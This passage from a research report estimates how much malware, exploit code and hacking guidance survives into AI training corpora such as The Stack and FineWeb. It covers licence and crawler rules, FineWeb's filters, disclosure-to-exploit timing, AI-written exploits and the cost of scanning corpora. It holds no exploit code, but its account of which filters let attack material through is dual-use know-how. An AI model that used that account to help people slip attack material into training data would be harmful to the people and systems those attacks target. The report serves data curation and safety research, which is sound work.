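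A higher estimate allows for repositories that the searches missed. If GitHub had 30,500 malware repositories in late 2019, as the reviewers' sample suggests, and the number then tripled every four years, it would have had about 150,000 by August 2025, when Hugging Face finished collecting The Stack v3. The earlier estimate for exploit repositories, including those without a CVE number, was about 48,000.

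| Estimate for The Stack v3 | Malware repositories | Exploit repositories | Share of 173 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known repositories only | 14,629 | 19,572 | 0.02% |
| Allowing for missed ones | 150,000 | 48,000 | 0.11% |

The automated search provides a partial check. If there were 150,000 repositories and they grew at that rate, about 36,000 would have appeared in the latest year, not far from the 27,600 estimated from the March 2025 search. Tenfold growth every four years would have produced about 860,000 malware repositories by August 2025. About 376,000 of those would have appeared in the latest year, nearly 14 times the search estimate, so the slower growth rate looks more plausible.

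These are shares of repositories, and the share of text could be quite different. Programs in *MASCOT* average 5,721 lines of code. At ten tokens per line, the 6,032 programs contain about 345 million tokens, more than all the public exploits counted earlier. That is 0.04% of the 775 billion tokens of source code used to train the largest StarCoder2 model. If there were 150,000 malware repositories of the same average size, they would contain 8.6 billion tokens, or almost 0.2% of The Stack v3's 4.9 trillion. Deduplication would reduce this figure, perhaps by a lot, because malware authors copy so much code.

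These estimates don't include vulnerable code, a separate problem that *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines. A program with a security hole can be attacked, but it doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack.

### Licences, opt-outs and deleted repositories

Licence rules strongly affect how much attack code a dataset contains. The first version of The Stack accepted only code with a permissive licence, which lets others reuse it with few conditions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that about 81% of repositories had no detectable licence, so the dataset left them out. The second and third versions keep such code.

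No study has counted exploit or malware repositories by licence. If they are licensed like other repositories, the first version of The Stack would have excluded at least 81% of the 34,201 known ones, leaving no more than about 6,500. The real number could be lower, because someone who uploads a quick exploit script has little reason to add a licence. However, The Stack included a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so an exploit from an unlicensed repository could still be included if a permissively licensed repository had a copy.

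Licences also affect which attack tools get in, regardless of how dangerous the tools are. Metasploit and the Nuclei templates have permissive licences, so all three versions could include them. However, sqlmap, a popular tool for testing databases for weaknesses, has a copyleft licence that would exclude all but unauthorised copies of it.

Opt-outs hardly affect the share of malware in The Stack v2. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations. Even if all 1,561 had contained malware, which is very unlikely, they would make up only 0.0015% of the dataset's repositories.

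Deletions may matter more. The Stack v2 came from Software Heritage, which can preserve a repository after GitHub or its owner deletes it. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face downloaded code directly from GitHub, so anything deleted before the crawl is missing. Of the 15,312 repositories that Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues collected from *SourceFinder* and hacking forums, 938 (6%) were already gone.

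### What newer code datasets remove

Version 1.2 of BigCode's *The Stack* dropped some files that had been flagged as malicious. The changelog describes the removal as "not exhaustive" and doesn't give the number of files removed. Version 1.3, from 2026, dropped repositories whose owners no longer have GitHub accounts. This may have removed some malware, since GitHub suspends accounts that break its rules.

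| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Code without a licence | Excluded | Kept | Kept |
| Malware removal | Some flagged files, from version 1.2 | 59,442 files | None listed |

The Stack v3 is the largest of the three. Hugging Face describes its cleaning process step by step, from licence detection to the removal of personal information, but the documentation doesn't mention a malware scan. Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code and that people could use models trained on it to write malware. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, repeats the first warning.

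Some general cleaning rules will still remove attack code. Hugging Face skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which would exclude most copies of exploits and malware. It also dropped compiled programs and, from the training set, files with large blocks of encoded data. But a short Python exploit or a keylogger in C++ would pass all these rules.

The full version of The Stack v3, which Hugging Face offers to developers who want to do their own filtering, keeps near-duplicates and includes the contents of about 15.6 billion file entries. If ClamAV flagged the same share of these as it did in The Stack v2, it would find about 1.4 million matches. Anyone could run this scan, but it would miss the same kinds of material as the v2 scan.

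Other open datasets, such as *The Common Pile v0.1*, reuse code from The Stack. *Common Corpus* (2025) took 283 billion tokens of permissively licensed code from the first two versions of The Stack. Any malware that the original cleaning missed could therefore end up in these datasets, unless it was excluded because of its licence.

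## How much published material never reaches a training corpus?

Most published offensive security material probably never reaches a web corpus like FineWeb, though some of the code enters code datasets separately. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran web pages and code through reproductions of four public filtering pipelines. FineWeb's filters kept about a third of ordinary English pages but only 0.3% of software documentation, which resembles a hacking guide in its mix of prose, commands and symbols. StarCoder2's filters kept 95% of GitHub code files. Nobody seems to have run the same test on exploit pages or hacking guides.

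### Sites that crawlers can't copy

Some security sites have closed, and others forbid scraping. Dang and colleagues found 21 candidate sources of PoCs but couldn't use nine of them. Three were defunct, including SecurityFocus and SecurityTracker, and another five, including WPScan, prohibited automated collection. Common Crawl may have saved the defunct sites while they were online, and a ban in the terms of service doesn't block a crawler.

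The terms differ a good deal between sites. In June 2024, Exploit Database's *Terms of Service* forbade copying without written permission but didn't mention AI. PentesterLab, which teaches penetration testing, bans training AI on its exercises, solutions and walkthroughs. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, allows bots that make at most one request per second.

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell each crawler which pages it may visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that, of the million most visited websites, 9.5% used this file to bar Common Crawl's crawler, 10.6% barred OpenAI's and 9.1% barred Anthropic's. Popular sites were stricter, and about a quarter of the top thousand barred OpenAI's. The rate also varied by subject, from 4% of shopping sites to more than 14% of news and entertainment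 sites. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for security sites. If they were typical, Common Crawl would miss about a tenth of them.

Stack Exchange hosts a question-and-answer site on information security. It serves any crawler not on a list of verified bots a robots.txt file that bars the crawler from the whole site.

These restrictions affect new crawls more than old ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that more than 20% of the text in FineWeb-Edu (a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value) from crawls before 2024 comes from domains that now bar Common Crawl. Blocked text can also get in when other pages quote it. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) removed blocked sites from FineWeb-Edu and still found passages from the New York Times and Stack Exchange on other pages. Exploits probably get around blocks more often than news articles do, because authors post the same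 exploit to several archives.

Common Crawl can miss text even on open sites because it saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run and load more text. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for eight public addresses that reportedly served junk text to AI crawlers, and found that text from only three. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one built its pages in the browser, and one had returned only notices that the crawler was making too many requests.

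### Forums, chat and video

A crawler without an account can't read a forum that requires a login. *ThreatCrawl* (2023), which describes a crawler for security websites, notes that many large platforms put their content behind a login. Its crawler skips YouTube and Facebook.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the attack material on underground forums or in private chat groups, so we can't say how it compares with the roughly 200,000 entries in public archives. Some of it leaks out because people copy code between these forums and GitHub. Exploits that brokers sell privately are unpublished, so they enter a corpus only if somebody leaks them or a researcher catches one in use and writes about it.

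Video is easier to reach, but a text crawler that visits a recorded hacking lecture might get the title and description without what the speaker says. Penedo and colleagues suggest that speech transcripts could improve datasets like FineWeb. Adding transcripts would also add any hacking tutorials they contain.

### Rules that remove code

FineWeb's rules for removing lines that mention JavaScript and pages that contain a curly bracket come from C4, a corpus Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the 2019 paper that introduced C4, explains the rules by noting that many scraped pages carried a warning to enable JavaScript and that curly brackets are common in code but not in ordinary prose.

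In tests by Penedo and colleagues, the bracket rule removed 2.8% of all tokens and the JavaScript rule less than 0.5%. Both almost certainly remove a much larger share of offensive security material. Programs in C, Java and PHP nearly always contain curly brackets, so the bracket rule removes nearly every page that includes an exploit in one of these languages, along with any explanation of the code, though a page with a short Python script might get through.

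The bracket rule may affect competition write-ups most. The flag in a CTF competition is usually a word followed by text in curly brackets, such as flag{well_done}. A write-up that prints the flag fails the rule even if the rest is plain English. Flags on practice machines are often a string of letters and digits, so write-ups of those machines are more likely to pass.

The JavaScript rule removes only the lines of a page that mention JavaScript, but in text taken from a web page a line is often a whole paragraph. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in other people's browsers. A guide to this technique might make little sense after losing every line that mentions JavaScript.

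Other corpora have similar rules. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) lists a cleaning function that deletes lines containing curly brackets or the start of an HTML script tag. Many demonstrations of cross-site scripting begin with that tag. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the multilingual corpus MADLAD-400 also filters on curly brackets and the word "Javascript".

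### Rules about the shape of a page

FineWeb also filters pages by layout and repetition. The table gives the share of all tokens each rule removed when Penedo and colleagues tested it on a 2019 crawl. The last column is a guess based on what the pages usually look like.

| FineWeb drops a page if | Tokens removed | Offensive pages most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a curly bracket | 2.8% | Competition write-ups, exploits in C or PHP |
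| No more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | Bare exploit scripts, pasted terminal output |
| Repeated lines hold at least 10% of its characters | 12.5% | Scanner logs |
| At least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% | Lists of commands or test inputs |

FineWeb also requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Zhang and colleagues found this rule was the main obstacle for software documentation. Of the 2,000 documents they tested from seven open-source projects, 0.3%, or about six, passed FineWeb's filters. C4, which has no such rule, kept 55.3%. A hacking guide full of port numbers, IP addresses and symbols could easily fail for the same reason.

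The 0.3% figure may be too low for hacking guides. Seven projects are a narrow sample, and guides such as Null Byte's tutorials probably contain more prose than reference documentation. The reproduced filters also seem somewhat too strict, because they rejected 15% of a sample of pages from FineWeb itself.

Length filters can also remove vulnerability records. C4 drops pages with fewer than five sentences, and FineWeb applies a minimum length too. Half of all CVE descriptions are about two sentences long, so a page containing only one of these would be too short. Records may therefore be rarer in FineWeb than the number of websites republishing them suggests.

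C4 also drops any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. This could remove lists of common passwords, since many people use swear words as passwords. FineWeb didn't adopt that rule.

### Blocklists of websites

Several corpora exclude websites based on UT1, a set of themed blocklists that schools use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that the UT1 maintainer updates the lists two or three times a week. One category covers hacking sites, so a corpus that applied the full set could lose a good deal of offensive security material.

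RefinedWeb, the corpus whose filters FineWeb partly copied, didn't apply that category. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists the ten categories that RefinedWeb did apply. Adult sites account for 4.5 million of the roughly 4.6 million entries. The categories closest to hacking are phishing and malware sites (42,445 entries), file hosts (909) and sites related to denial-of-service attacks (421), which overwhelm a server with traffic. An ordinary exploit archive would not belong in any of these. Penedo and colleagues say only that FineWeb's blocklist is meant to remove adult content, so it probably doesn't block hacking sites either.

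*FLUX* (2026) describes a newer corpus that excludes websites listed in any UT1 category, which would include hacking. The blocklist removed only 0.26% of the data, and the share of offensive security material it removed is unknown.

Blocklists also block harmless sites. When the RefinedWeb team tested its list on 832 million pages, 0.73% matched. Fewer than 100 harmless domains, including some blogging platforms, accounted for a significant part of those matches, and the team removed them from the list. Many hacking write-ups are on personal blogs, so mistakenly blocking one blogging platform could remove thousands of them.

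RefinedWeb left out GitHub, Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News to avoid duplicates, because developers often add text from these sites separately. A model trained only on RefinedWeb would therefore miss the READMEs of GitHub exploits, but one trained on a mixture might get them from another dataset.

### Languages other than English

The language filter removes more pages than any rule about code. Of the raw Common Crawl pages that Zhang and colleagues sampled, 28.1% were in English. C4 used a different classifier from FineWeb's and required an English score of 0.99, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Security sites in Chinese or Russian fail the language filters of both corpora.

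For Chinese-language material, the exploit archive Seebug gives some idea of the loss. Its 44,232 reports are about 22% of the 204,000 that Dang and colleagues collected outside the three bug trackers. Leaving out Seebug would lose less than 22% of the distinct exploits, because archives overlap. There is no similar count for Russian sites.

A multilingual corpus such as FineWeb2 may include these pages, so an English-only corpus, even one from the same crawl, is a poor guide to what hacking material a multilingual model was trained on.

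### Following a page from crawl to corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues followed text through every stage to learn whether an attacker could influence language models by posting comments under web articles. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid disturbing real websites, they replaced the existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages. They then ran these copies through the text extraction and filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

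| Stage | Share that passes | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and web address | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 3.9% |

About one in 25 inserted comments reached the end of the pipeline. In the three filtering stages, 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed, compared with 5.5% of pages with inserted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment of about 37 words hardly changes a page.

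The same should be true of attack material. Filters will usually keep or drop three lines of exploit code at the end of a long news article along with the article, unless the code contains a curly bracket. A page that is mostly code has to pass the filters based on the code itself.

Without the English filter, about 10% of the comments would have survived, assuming the other rates stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues found that 33.2% of English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 46.8% passed C4's. Survival rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the pages and filters differ.

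Applying these rates lowers the earlier estimate for exploit archives, which assumed that FineWeb held six copies of every page, or 1.2 billion tokens. FineWeb would have about 400 million tokens from the archives if their pages survive as often as ordinary English pages, and about 4 million if they survive only as often as software documentation. Looking up a few hundred known Exploit-DB pages in FineWeb would show which figure is closer, since FineWeb records the URL of every page.

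### Code that returns through code datasets

Code that the web filters reject can still reach a model through a dataset like The Stack. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,000 files from 104 GitHub repositories with between 5 and 500 stars, and 95.0% passed StarCoder2's filters. They didn't apply licence rules, which would exclude some files from certain datasets.

This route recovers only part of what the web filters remove. The main exploit archives and research sites have about 198,000 entries, while searches by CVE number found fewer than 20,000 exploit repositories on GitHub. Unless someone has copied the archives to GitHub, most of those entries have no counterpart there. The explanation that accompanies the code is also harder to recover. A README may include instructions for running an exploit, but a blog post is more likely to explain how its author found the flaw.

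### What the leading laboratories may have instead

The leading laboratories can collect material that public corpora lack. Graf and colleagues caution that the laboratories' own crawlers may visit different sites from Common Crawl's and revisit them at different intervals.

Laboratories can also buy access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and some other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block those of its competitors, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe. Exploit archives could make similar deals. Packet Storm, one of the largest, already offers licensed access to its data, including a tier for high-volume users. Whether any laboratory has bought such data for training isn't public.

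Conversations with users may be another source of training text. If a user asks a chatbot to read a web page, the page's text can end up in the chat. A company that trains on chats could therefore get text from a site that blocks its training crawler but not the one that fetches pages for users.

Some training text is synthetic, meaning a language model wrote or reworded it. To test what rewording removes, Graf and colleagues inserted various kinds of text into pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages. The content of harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewording a hacking guide would therefore probably preserve its explanation of the method, but might garble the encoded data that an exploit needs to run.

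Models also learn from training environments, where they attempt tasks and improve through practice. The simulated hacking sessions described earlier improved models in a similar way. Counting the text in a web crawl does not measure how much of this kind of training a laboratory does.

Most of these sources would give a laboratory more offensive material than FineWeb contains, although a laboratory could also have filtered it out. Public corpora can indicate the order of magnitude for cybersecurity text as a whole. They are a weaker guide for pages full of commands and code, because C4's filters kept well over 100 times as much software documentation as FineWeb's did.

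## How soon after a disclosure does new attack material appear?

When a vulnerability gets an exploit on GitHub, the first one usually appears within a week of the CVE record. Akhoundali and colleagues measured a median lag of six days in 2023 and 2024 and one day in 2025, although part of that drop may come from when they collected their data. The text then takes months to reach a trained model. The number of new vulnerabilities, which more than quadrupled in the year to November 2026, affects a training corpus more than the lag does.

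### A fourfold rise in CVEs

Akhoundali and colleagues report 212 new CVEs a day, a number growing by 21.1% a year. Epoch AI's monthly counts show about the same daily number in May 2026, but 574 a day in November. From September to November 2026, the CVE catalogue gained 49,146 entries, compared with 11,556 in the same months of 2025. At 21.1% a year, an increase that large would take more than seven years.

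Forecasters underestimated the rise all year. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted 59,427 CVEs for 2026, and in June it raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The catalogue passed 66,000 in September. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report from the end of that month, gives a new projection of 96,000, which the catalogue passed in mid-November. Counts differ slightly by source, with VulnCheck reporting 100,222 on 13 November and the website CVE.ICU reporting 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

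Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a model that finds flaws in their software, had led to only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. But Garrity (2026) writes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings by the middle of the year. Many more CVEs could therefore follow. Some of the growth is administrative, because the CVE Program has let more organisations issue CVE numbers, as the tracking site Zero Day Clock points out.

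A rise in CVE records may not bring a rise in attack material. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs numbered in 2025, or about 22% of that year's CVEs. Dang and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, for the whole catalogue. If the share holds, November's entries will eventually lead to about 5,200 exploits. The monthly total may stay closer to 2025's average of 1,200 if exploit writers can't keep up.

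At 1,000 tokens per exploit, those two rates come to 62 million and 14 million tokens a year. The public exploits counted earlier total about 290 million tokens, so a year of new exploits would add between 5% and 21%. New CVE records would add another 64 million tokens a year at November's rate, assuming 310 tokens per record.

The higher figure is plausible because serious flaws, which exploit writers prefer, have multiplied too. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that well-known vendors and open-source projects disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026. That was about 3.5 times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced the model used in Glasswing.

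NIST can no longer keep up with CVE records. It enriched (added details to) nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still had a backlog (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritized three groups: flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software (The Hacker News, 2026). Other entries stay in the NVD without the added details, though users can ask NIST to add them.

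New attack material could be harder to find when NIST doesn't enrich an NVD entry, because the entry may lack the "Exploit" labels that the NVD puts on some links. Those labels helped Dang and colleagues locate exploit pages.

### Is the fall from six days to one real?

Akhoundali and colleagues measured the time from a CVE's publication to the first GitHub repository with an exploit for it. The median was one day, counting only the roughly 2.5% of CVEs that have such a repository.

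The data also stop on 11 February 2026. That left three years for an exploit to appear for a CVE from January 2023, but only six weeks for one from 31 December 2025. Slower exploits for 2025 CVEs had not yet appeared, so the researchers could count only the faster ones.

Suppose 100 of a year's CVEs will eventually get a GitHub exploit, 42 of them within a day, and the median is six days. If the slowest 18 exploits don't exist yet when somebody collects the data, more than half of the remaining 82 appeared within a day. The measured median is then one day, even though exploits aren't appearing faster. In general, if a share *a* of the exploits appear within a day, the median drops to one day once the missing share exceeds 1 − 2*a*. That threshold is 16% when *a* is 42% and 30% when *a* is 35%.

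Nobody has published the missing share for 2025. The median was the same for CVEs from 2023 and 2024, and exploits for the 2024 CVEs had at least 13 months to appear, so exploits that take longer than that probably make little difference. The bias depends mainly on how many exploits appear between six weeks and 13 months after the CVE.

All of this assumes that the yearly medians group CVEs by the year each CVE was published. The paper doesn't specify whether it groups them this way or by the year of the exploit. If it uses the exploit's year, a 2025 exploit for a 2022 flaw counts towards 2025, and this bias disappears. A smaller bias replaces it, because a growing catalogue gives exploit writers more new flaws relative to old ones. The catalogue's yearly intake grew by only 20% in 2025, so in that case most of the fall would be real.

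A fairer comparison would count only exploits that appeared within 42 days of the CVE, because every CVE published by the end of 2025 had been public for at least that long. The medians for 2023 and 2024 would fall too, and any remaining difference would be a real change in speed.

The publication date, from which the lag is measured, now comes sooner after a CVE number is reserved. The average wait between reserving a number and publishing its record fell from more than 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024, according to *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026). Earlier publication would lengthen the measured lag, so it can't explain why the lag has fallen.

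### What other studies found

A median lag of a day or two doesn't need AI to explain it, because lags were already this short before language models could write useful exploits. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, which found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs. The median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91, because a minority of exploits appeared very late.

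*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) later found a longer lag, with a median of 12 days from disclosure to the first PoC. It matched CVEs to PoCs from four public sources, using data from 30 September 2025, and included only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 that were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Such flaws may not get PoCs sooner than others, because attackers can exploit a flaw before code for it is public, and CISA's list includes many older flaws.

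The medians range from one to 12 days, depending on which flaws and sources a study includes. Suciu and colleagues studied how likely a flaw is to get a working exploit. Akhoundali and colleagues wanted to compare their results with that work, but its data aren't public and its web application has gone offline.

### Attacks before publication

Attackers may have an exploit long before anyone publishes one. VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.6% of those added in 2024 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. The share rose to 29% in 2025 and fell back to 23% in the first half of 2026.

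The table shows the full breakdown from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The first row includes two vulnerabilities in each period that had no published CVE record.

| First evidence of exploitation | Added in 2025 | Added in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
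| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median time from CVE to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list. The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, from 38% to 39%. Garrity reads the lower median as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but the large number of new CVEs could have lowered it even if attackers worked at the same speed as before.

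These figures also depend on which list of vulnerabilities is used. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from publication to inclusion in CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. CISA's list has about a third as many vulnerabilities as VulnCheck's. Among 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, Charrier and Weiner counted 97 zero-days, meaning attackers used them before a patch existed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites their result alongside Householder's.

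An attack adds material to a corpus only if somebody publishes the exploit or describes it in detail. Roughly a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to VulnCheck.

### Disclosures day by day

Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,603 CVEs whose GitHub exploit appeared at least a day before the CVE record, and 561 where the two appeared at the same time. Together these make up more than a quarter of the published CVEs with a GitHub exploit. Many of the flaws were already public, however, because a vendor or researcher had announced them before the CVE record came out. The researchers give dates for several cases, including these four:

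| Flaw | First public notice | Exploit on GitHub | CVE record | Notice to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring4Shell | 31 March 2022 | 30 March 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 1 day before |
| CVE-2022-2588, in Linux | 18 August 2022 | 20 September 2022 | 8 January 2024 | 33 days after |
| CVE-2024-45519, in Zimbra | 4 September 2024 | 28 September 2024 | 2 October 2024 | 24 days after |
| CVE-2025-0411, in 7-Zip | 19 January 2025 | 22 January 2025 | 25 January 2025 | 3 days after |

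The Linux exploit appeared a month after a public notice, though 475 days before the date of the CVE. Only Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java toolkit, had an exploit before its first notice. Somebody created an empty repository for it on 29 March 2022 and a proof-of-concept exploit followed the next day. The vendor published its advisory on 31 March, the CVE record appeared on 1 April, and CISA added the flaw to its list on 4 April.

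A well-known flaw can attract dozens of repositories within days. Red Hat announced CVE-2021-4034, which affects most versions of Linux, on 25 January 2022. GitHub users had created 68 repositories for it by 27 January, the day before its CVE record came out.

React2Shell, the React flaw described earlier, drew even more attack material. A working PoC appeared the day after disclosure, and within a week VulnCheck had reviewed 255 exploits on GitHub and approved 128.

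Log4Shell had the most repositories in Robin The's study, with 408. React2Shell drew more than half that number in a week, though the counting methods differed. The 128 exploits that VulnCheck approved were still less than 1% of those it tracked for 2025 CVEs, and most flaws attract far less interest.

### Exploits written by AI

AI systems can start writing PoCs from a patch before the CVE is published. The patch shows which lines of code the developers changed, and this helps a skilled reader work out what was wrong. *PoCEvolve* (2026) presents a system that writes PoCs from patches for JavaScript flaws. To measure the head start such a system would have, the researchers examined 26,803 CVEs with a patch on GitHub. Developers had committed a fix before the CVE came out in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147.

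About 70% of these patches contain no test files, so the system has no ready-made demonstration of the flaw and has to work out how to trigger it.

Generating and publishing a PoC for each of the 26,803 CVEs would cover three times as many CVEs as GitHub's exploit repositories do now. At 1,000 tokens each, the new PoCs would total 27 million tokens. A real system would fail on some CVEs, but people could also run it several times and publish every version.

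The measured increase is modest so far. VulnCheck reports that the number of same-year CVEs with an exploit rose by 16.5% in 2025, and that AI-generated code, some of it nonfunctional, accounted for much of the growth. The increase amounts to about 1,500 CVEs. Epoch AI counted 20% more new CVEs that year than in 2024, so the share with an exploit did not rise. Models have become much better at writing exploits since then, and the 2026 figures may be quite different.

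Criminals also write exploits with AI, but they have little reason to publish them. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The script targeted a popular tool for managing computers through a web page. Google recognised the script as AI-written partly from its invented severity score and textbook formatting. Google told the vendor about the flaw, and its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests this may have prevented the planned mass attack.

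AI can also speed up the work that follows a disclosure. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using it to compare software versions, patches and published PoCs. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI agent found in early 2026. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven days, but that speed doesn't establish that the groups used AI.

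The large number of AI-assisted reports has changed how some developers disclose flaws. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October 2026, the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, has handled low- and medium-severity reports as public GitHub issues. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity. If one of these public reports includes steps for triggering the flaw, the steps are available before a patch or CVE record exists, and a code dataset that collects GitHub issues could include them.

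### From publication to a trained model

A new exploit reaches a model only after a crawler copies it, somebody builds a dataset and a developer trains the model. The first step can be quick. FineWeb gained nine Common Crawl snapshots between early 2024 and that December, about one a month. A page that the next snapshot includes would therefore be copied about two weeks after it appears, on average, but the crawler doesn't visit every page each time.

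The later steps take longer. StarCoder2, released in February 2024, was trained on code that Software Heritage had archived by 6 September 2023, nearly six months earlier. RedSage appeared in 2026 and was trained on web text no newer than December 2024, more than a year earlier. The leading laboratories run their own crawlers and may work faster.

Code datasets quickly fall behind the CVE catalogue. Hugging Face stopped collecting code for The Stack v3 in August 2025, so the dataset has no React2Shell exploits. By Epoch AI's counts, organisations published another 126,000 CVEs between September 2025 and 5 December 2026, about 30% of the catalogue. About half of the catalogue dates from after September 2023, when The Stack v2's code ends. Developers who train on these datasets today avoid nearly all the exploits for these later flaws without filtering.

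Compared with delays of months, it hardly matters whether the lag is six days or one. At November's rate, about 2,900 new CVEs are published every five days, and some 600 of them would get an exploit if the share stays near 22%. So if every exploit appeared five days sooner, a corpus with a fixed end date would have exploits for roughly 600 more CVEs, which is few compared with the nearly 50,000 for which Dang and colleagues had already found PoCs.

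Attackers can use a new exploit before any model has been trained on it. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using a public PoC began within 48 hours of its publication, according to Cornelißen. A model that can search the web can read the PoC on the day it appears, whatever its training data contained.

But exploits that reach a model a year late can still help attackers. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year before the first known attack.

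## What does it cost to search a whole corpus for this material?

Searching a whole corpus for offensive security material would cost little compared with training a large model. One pass over FineWeb with a small classifier takes about 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or 0.6% of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.) Paying experts to check the classifier's decisions could cost more than the computing. Nobody seems to have published the cost of such a search, so these estimates are based on a formula and on filters for other subjects.

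| Cost | What it pays for | Rough amount for FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One pass over 17.2 trillion tokens | $8,000 to $28,000 |
| Labels | Examples for training the classifier | Up to about $1,000 |
| Expert review | Reading samples of flagged and unflagged pages | $17,000 to $92,000 |
| Upkeep | Scanning new crawls | $3,000 a year, plus a full pass whenever the classifier changes |

The table assumes $3 an hour for an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip for AI, and $100 an hour for a security expert.

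### Operations and hours

To process one token, a neural network uses each of its parameters about once, for one multiplication and one addition. A classifier with *n* parameters therefore needs about 2*nD* operations to score *D* tokens. Training a model with *N* parameters takes about 6*ND*: 2*ND* to process the text and another 4*ND* to work out how to adjust the parameters. The cost of scanning relative to training is

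2*nD* / 6*ND* = *n* / 3*N*

Because the number of tokens cancels out, the ratio applies to a laboratory's unpublished corpus of any size, provided the laboratory trains on the text it scans.

Suryanto and colleagues searched FineWeb with ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, scanning 17.2 trillion tokens takes 5.1 × 10²¹ operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same text takes 8.3 × 10²³ operations, so the scan adds 0.6%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training takes 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations and the scan adds 0.05%.

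Two things can raise that share. First, some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and *N* then counts only those. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion per token, so the scan would add 1.7%. Second, the developer may scan text that it later discards for other reasons. FineWeb-Edu keeps only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so scanning all of FineWeb to train an 8-billion-parameter model on that subset would add about 7%. The developer can avoid this second increase by running the security filter last.

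How many hours the scan takes depends on how fast the chips run in practice. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured 558 trillion while training their models. At that speed, the scan would take about 2,600 H100-hours.

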